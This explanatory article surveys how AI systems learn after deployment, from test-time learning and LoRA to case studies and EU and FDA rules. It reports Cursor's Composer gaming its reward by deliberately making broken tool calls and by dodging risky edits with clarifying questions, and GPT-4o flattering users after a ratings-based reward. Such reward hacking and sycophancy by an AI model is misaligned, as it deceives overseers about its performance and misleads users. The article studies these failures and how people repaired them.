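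Honest feedback from a capable teacher also had limited effect within a conversation. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on difficult mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. Larger models made better use of the teacher's comments, but all four still failed many problems after several rounds. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

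### Updating a language model from its own inputs

Test-time learning is the equivalent of test-time adaptation for language models. Niu and colleagues distinguish test-time learning, which leaves a lasting or partly lasting change in the model's state, from test-time scaling, which uses more computation on an answer and usually leaves no change. They count prompts and external memory as part of the state, so their definition of learning includes more than weight updates. Asking a model to reread its answer and taking a vote among several attempts are both forms of scaling.

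A system can spend extra computation on a problem and then use the result as a training label. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and answers "12" six times and "15" four times. The system can treat "12" as correct and train the model to give it more often. If the majority is usually right, the model may improve across many problems. But if the answer to this one is 15, the update makes the model less likely to give the right answer, just as lowering entropy reinforces a classifier's confident mistakes. Running code or using another reliable checker could prevent this by supplying a label that doesn't depend on how often the model gives each answer.

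Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many methods train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix of weights $W$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain about 66,000 weights, or 0.4% of the number in $W$. Removing the addition restores the original model. According to the Transformer article, LoRA works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

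Google researchers published a design called Titans in December 2024. A small memory network runs beside the main model and updates its weights when it encounters surprising text, while the main model stays frozen. Measuring surprise requires no labels, because the next piece of text shows how good the prediction was. But surprise doesn't show whether the text is true, so a false statement could also change the memory.

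### Whether deployed models need weight updates

AI researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. According to the Transformer article, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major bottleneck. Two people at Anthropic disputed how hard the problem is, though not whether it needs solving. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

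Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed with Patel that a new method was needed. He argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that language models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues against relying on long contexts, but first presents the case for it. New employees often need six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, meaning the text it can use at once, it might learn the job without changing its weights. Training already seems to be making models better at learning within a session, and developers can spread the cost of that training over billions of sessions.

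The context length required depends on the job. A job that produces 50,000 tokens a day would produce 6.25 million in six months, or about 125 working days, while the largest contexts that the Transformer article mentions hold one to two million. A summary or a searchable database could reduce the context needed, but only if it kept the details that later turned out to matter.

Patel objects that storing ever more experience doesn't scale. He argues that compressing it into weights helps people and networks generalise, and that what a model learns in one session is wasted if other sessions can't use it. Deployment shows which mistakes a model makes in real work. For skills such as running a business or winning a court case, developers can't build a simulator that lets the model practise thousands of times.

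His argument about waste is stronger for updates that collect lessons from many users than for one long job, where the context could hold the lessons. It doesn't show that the weights must change during use, because developers can instead gather the lessons and train the next version on them. The experiments on feedback don't settle the question either. The regular-expression test shows that a model can use precise corrections in its context well, but it covered a few attempts at a small task, not months of work.

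If a model's weights are updated with a false correction, the mistake can spread to other conversations, whereas a false correction kept within one conversation affects only that one. According to the Transformer article, if a model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training.

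## What systems in use show

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed AI models "learn essentially nothing". They argue that when conditions change, human experts have to collect new data and build a new model. They don't think a larger training set would solve the problem, because real conditions keep changing and always include rare cases that the training data missed.

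However, some systems change during use. They differ in what reveals an error, where the right answer comes from, how soon the model changes and what safeguards apply to the update.

### Labels from a second source

The DARPA Grand Challenge of 2005 was a desert race for driverless cars. The winning car had lasers that could find drivable ground, but only a short distance ahead. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, describe how the car used a camera to see farther:

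1. The lasers find a patch of drivable road near the car.
2. A program finds the same patch in the camera picture and builds a model of what it looks like.
3. The program marks more distant ground that looks similar as drivable and adds it to the map that the car uses to plan its path.

The lasers therefore labelled the camera's pictures as the car drove, without a person's help. The system could keep matching its model to the ground ahead, so it also did not need to detect mistakes. The model was a statistical description of the road's colours, much simpler than a neural network.

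The method assumes that distant ground is drivable if it looks like the road nearby. The system could therefore misclassify a rock of the same colour as the road until the lasers came close enough to measure it. But after the race, Dahlkamp and colleagues analysed the car's log files and concluded that it could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera.

A brain-computer interface is a closer test because it updates a neural network. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who tried to write sentences by hand while electrodes recorded his brain activity. A network converted the activity into letters. The recorded signals change over days and even minutes, for example because the electrodes move, so users of such devices often have to stop and recalibrate them.

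Fan and colleagues used language models to supply the labels instead. The system works as follows:

1. The network gives a probability for each letter and punctuation mark.
2. A small language model turns these probabilities into likely sentences, and a larger one, GPT2-XL, picks the best.
3. The system treats the chosen sentence as the correct label and trains the network to produce it from the same brain activity.
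4. The updated network reads the next sentence.

Suppose the man tries to write "the" and the network outputs "thw". The language model assigns "the" a much higher probability, so the update trains the network to decode the activity it mistook for "w" as "e". Calculating the training loss requires only the text, not when he wrote each letter.

The man used the system about once a month for 403 days. In each session, he copied some sentences with the original network, whose weights stayed fixed, and some with one that updated itself. The updated network and its language models got 93.8% of the words right on average, compared with about 73.5% without updates. An update took about nine seconds, while writing a sentence took 36 seconds.

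Fan and colleagues also ran several methods on the same recordings from part of this period:

| Method | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| No updates | 23.2% |
| Aligning the new signals with old ones, without labels | 23.0% |
| Training on text corrected by the language models | 3.7% |
| Training on the true text | 2.1% |

The alignment method, like recomputing a network's normalisation statistics, tries to undo a shift by making new data look like old data. It had worked in an earlier study of cursor control but did almost nothing here. Fan and colleagues suggest that handwriting involves more complex brain activity, which is harder to realign.

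Most of the benefit depended on the language models. The network got 19.2% of letters wrong after training on its own uncorrected output, and 4.8% after training on output the language models had corrected. The language models contained information about English that the network lacked, so their corrections did more than repeat its own answers.

The system had no separate test that an update had to pass. It limited the risk by mixing earlier recordings into each update, which is a form of replay. It also stopped training once the loss fell below a threshold, because longer training could make the network learn the mistakes that remained in the corrected text. Without replay, the share of wrong letters rose from 4.8% to 6.4%.

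These results come from one person who copied ordinary English sentences in a supervised trial. If someone wrote an unusual name, the language model might replace it with a common word, and the update would then teach the network the wrong letters. When Fan and colleagues simulated poor labels by changing letters in the true text, the network's errors rose almost in proportion.

### Measured outcomes

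For some tasks, the right answer becomes known without any labelling. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system called LEAP that chooses hardware for jobs that train AI models. It predicts how fast a job will run on different hardware, and the job's actual speed later shows how good the prediction was. Every night, a program retrains the predictor on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempts to run a job.

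The program leaves the most recent day's data out of training and uses it to measure accuracy. Each run saves a separate, unalterable version of the model, and the production system then switches to that version unless the run is a test. Operators could roll back to a saved version, though the system keeps them for only a limited time.

LEAP's predictor consists of 13 specialised models and a classifier that chooses among them. Although these need not be neural networks, the example shows how much easier learning becomes when every prediction has a measurable outcome. However, a job's speed can be measured only on the hardware where it runs. If the predictor wrongly predicts that some hardware is slow and stops choosing it, the new data may contain few examples that could correct the mistake.

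### A fixed budget for labels

Security classifiers rarely get labels easily, and people who write malicious software (malware) change it to avoid detection. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) trained a classifier on one year of apps. Within six months, its F1 score on new apps had fallen from 0.99 to 0.76. Over about seven years, a classifier that never changed missed an average of 38% of malware.

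Chen and colleagues then tested how much a fixed number of new labels could help. Each month, the system selected the apps it was least certain about, got labels for them and continued training. They tested the classifier on apps from the following month, which it had not yet seen.

To measure uncertainty, the system uses distances between apps in the network's feature space. Training tries to place two harmless apps, or two malicious ones, within a distance $m$ of each other. It tries to keep a harmless app and a malicious one at least $2m$ apart. For a new app, the system finds the most similar training apps and computes

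$$U = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\max(0,\,d_j-m) + \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O}\max(0,\,2m-d_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to training app $j$. $S$ contains the similar apps whose labels match the network's answer for the new app, and $O$ contains the others. The full score also includes a term that is high when the network's confidence is low.

Suppose $m$ is 1 and the network calls a new app harmless. If all its neighbours are harmless apps at a distance of 0.8, $U$ is zero. If some of its neighbours are malicious apps at a distance of 0.7, $U$ rises to 1.3, and the app becomes a good candidate for an analyst to check. This can catch a mistake even when the network is confident, if the new app lies near known malware.

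The results varied greatly between two collections of apps:

| Labels per month | Malware missed, apps from 2013–2018 | Malware missed, apps from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

The classifier falsely flagged at most about 0.5% of harmless apps in all these tests. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14.1% of malware in the first collection and 40.3% in the second. The new method missed less malware in both, but on the newer apps, increasing the monthly labels from 50 to 200 did not reduce the share it missed.

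The older collection had about 4,000 apps a month, so 200 labels covered about 5% of them. An antivirus company can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples in a day. The same number of labels would cover a tiny share of those, so the company would need many more labels or a very good way of choosing which samples to label.

Chen and colleagues took the labels for their experiment from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, instead of having analysts label the apps. They assumed that these verdicts become correct over time. For the newer collection, they used malware that more than 15 programs had flagged and harmless apps that none had flagged. This leaves out disputed apps, which real analysts would also have to judge.

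The labels in the experiment also arrived in time for each monthly update. *ActDroid* (2024) studied Android malware detection with delayed labels and found that developers who ignore the delay can make misleading design choices. Its method selects which apps to label, which made up for the accuracy lost to delays and allowed training with up to 76% less labelled data.

An earlier detector, DroidEvolver, trained on its own predictions to avoid the need for labelling. According to Chen and colleagues, later research found that it quickly poisoned itself. Its own mistakes became training data, so no attacker had to supply false labels. The brain-computer interface also trained on labels that no person had checked, but its language models could correct many of the network's errors before the update.

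### Keeping earlier lessons

Repeated updates can also undo earlier ones. Replay can prevent this, but a factory may have too much data to store, or rules that forbid keeping it. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposed recovering old examples from the network's weights. Their method relies on a theoretical result about certain networks after training. The weights are then approximately a weighted sum of the gradients for the training examples:

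$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

$\Phi$ is the network's output, $\theta$ its weights, $x_i$ a training example and $\lambda_i$ the size of that example's contribution. The method starts with random inputs and assigns them labels from the known classes. It then adjusts the inputs and their contributions until the sum is as close as possible to the actual weights. The reconstructed inputs take the place of stored examples in the next round of training.

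The theory covers networks without certain common parts, such as bias terms, which add a constant to a layer's output. If a program can reconstruct the old data from the weights, keeping the weights may also mean keeping some of that data, which may be a problem when privacy or company rules prevent storing it.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, adds tests on predictive maintenance at the engineering company Bosch. Predictive maintenance uses machine data to anticipate faults. One test uses data from a high-volume process for machining precision parts, and another uses streaming machine data. The paper reports large gains over existing methods in all its experiments. However, the machining test replays recorded data, so it can show that a network forgets less but not that its updates prevented faults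 in a working factory.

*ESCROW* (2026) found similar forgetting in AI agents that carry out business tasks under company policies. Its method revises an agent's stored bank of entries in response to feedback from production. The test replayed four 15-day periods of 210 cases each. One version kept its resolved cases and used them when writing and testing later revisions, while the other did not.

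Without the stored cases, the share of old cases that the agent could solve within a set number of attempts fell from 86% to 70% over the four rounds. The agent did about as well on new cases with or without the stored ones.

### Learning from users' reactions

Users can reveal mistakes without giving the right answer. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, which can edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Cursor published in March 2026, describe how the company trains Composer on users' reactions:

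1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. A program turns these responses into rewards, numbers that say how good or bad each result was.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to adjust the weights.
4. The company runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, users receive the new version.

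Cursor updates one of its models from feedback in a cycle that takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens. It first used this approach for Tab, another of its models. Frequent updates help because the feedback then concerns the version being trained, or one very close to it, rather than an older version whose behaviour has since changed.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure quality only indirectly, since a user may keep an edit with an undiscovered bug or delete a good one after changing the plan.

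Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, such as with an invalid command to read a file. Composer began making such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad reward.

For example, suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, but a broken tool call that the program ignores effectively scores 0, which is higher. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They would then score −1 in this example, making an honest attempt the better choice.

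A second case was harder to spot. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, so Cursor could not penalise them all. Its staff changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to discover with real users, who complain when the model fails to do its job, than in a simulation, where a trick may only produce a higher score. The examples partly support this, but in both cases people had to recognise the problem and repair the reward. Training more often on the original rewards would probably have strengthened the unwanted behaviour. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss users who deliberately give false feedback.

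OpenAI had a similar problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour. Results from standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong. OpenAI released the update and began restoring an earlier version a few days later.

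The users' ratings were feedback, but they measured whether people liked an answer. A person who asks whether a business plan is sound may prefer praise to an accurate warning. More ratings of the same kind would not fix the problem, because they would still measure what people liked.

### The cases compared

The Android malware, Bosch maintenance and business agent rows below describe experiments on recorded data. The other rows describe systems that people used while the model was changing or between its updates.

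| System | What revealed an error | Source of the right answer | Time until the model changed | Protection for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert-race car | No separate alarm | Lasers | While driving | Lasers measured the ground again at close range |
| Brain-computer interface | Unlikely text | Language models | Seconds after each sentence | Replay and a stopping rule |
| Hardware predictor | Measured speed of the job | The same measurement | One night | A held-out day and saved versions |
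| Android malware | Uncertainty score | Antivirus verdicts in place of analysts | One month | Earlier labelled apps in the training data |
| Bosch maintenance | No separate alarm | Labels in the dataset | With each new set of data | Reconstructed examples |
| Business agent | Feedback from production | Feedback from production | 15 days | Stored cases |
| Composer | Users' reactions | None, only a reward | About five hours | Tests before release and monitoring |
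| GPT-4o | Users' ratings | None, only a rating | At the next release | Tests, which missed the problem, and a rollback |

How quickly the systems could update depended largely on where their feedback came from. The car and the brain-computer interface could update within seconds or minutes because another part of the system supplied the labels. Composer needed billions of tokens for each update because users' reactions are noisy and give little information about what it should have done instead.

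None of these cases shows a network recovering from attackers who study each new version. Malware authors do adapt, but the Android experiment used existing apps, so nobody could design one to fool the updated classifier. The experiments with Go programs are a better guide to such attacks, and in those experiments the attackers kept finding new weaknesses.

### Whether these systems learn by themselves

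Dupoux and colleagues' claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing is false if taken literally. The brain-computer interface changed the weights of a neural network after every sentence, without anyone having to collect labels or build a new model. The car had done something similar with a simpler model 20 years before the claim.

They also make a more limited claim, which fits the evidence better. They argue that people do much of the work of learning in current systems by choosing the data, deciding how to train on it and combining the training methods. People made such choices even in the most automatic cases. Dahlkamp and colleagues decided to use the laser data to train the camera system. Fan and colleagues chose the language models, the share of old data in each update and when to stop training. People at Cursor had to repair the reward after Composer had learned the wrong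 behaviour.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that would make more of these decisions itself. One part would learn by observing, as a language model does when it predicts text. Another would learn by acting and seeing what happens. The first could give the second a compact description of the world, so the system would need fewer trials. A third part, System M, would control both. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, System M would use signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty to decide what to pay attention to and when to explore.

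The proposal is to develop System M through a process modelled on evolution. Many simulated agents would each learn over a lifetime, and the process would favour versions of System M whose agents learned quickly and reliably in varied environments. The plan is untested and would take a great deal of computing power.

System M would still face the problems seen in the simpler cases. Uncertainty does not reveal every confident mistake, and prediction errors are informative only if the system eventually observes the outcome. Composer's behaviour also suggests that giving a model more control over its own training data is risky. Composer found a way to remove its likely failures from the data, which raised its reward without making it better at the tasks. A controller that chose its own examples would need a reward it could not raise this way.

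### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. If these systems continue to learn after release, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. DroidEvolver illustrates this kind of feedback loop, although the rule applies only to uses the Act classes as high-risk. The article also calls for measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, where appropriate.

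These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application instead. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

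This approach suits periodic retraining, because the manufacturer can test each version before patients depend on it. It is harder to use with a device that changes every minute. Fan and colleagues ran their trial under an FDA exemption for experimental devices. They had no test set for the updates, because new data was scarce and the brain signals kept changing. A manufacturer could ask users to copy a few known sentences occasionally and restore earlier weights if errors increased, but that would bring back some of the interruptions that automatic recalibration is meant to avoid.
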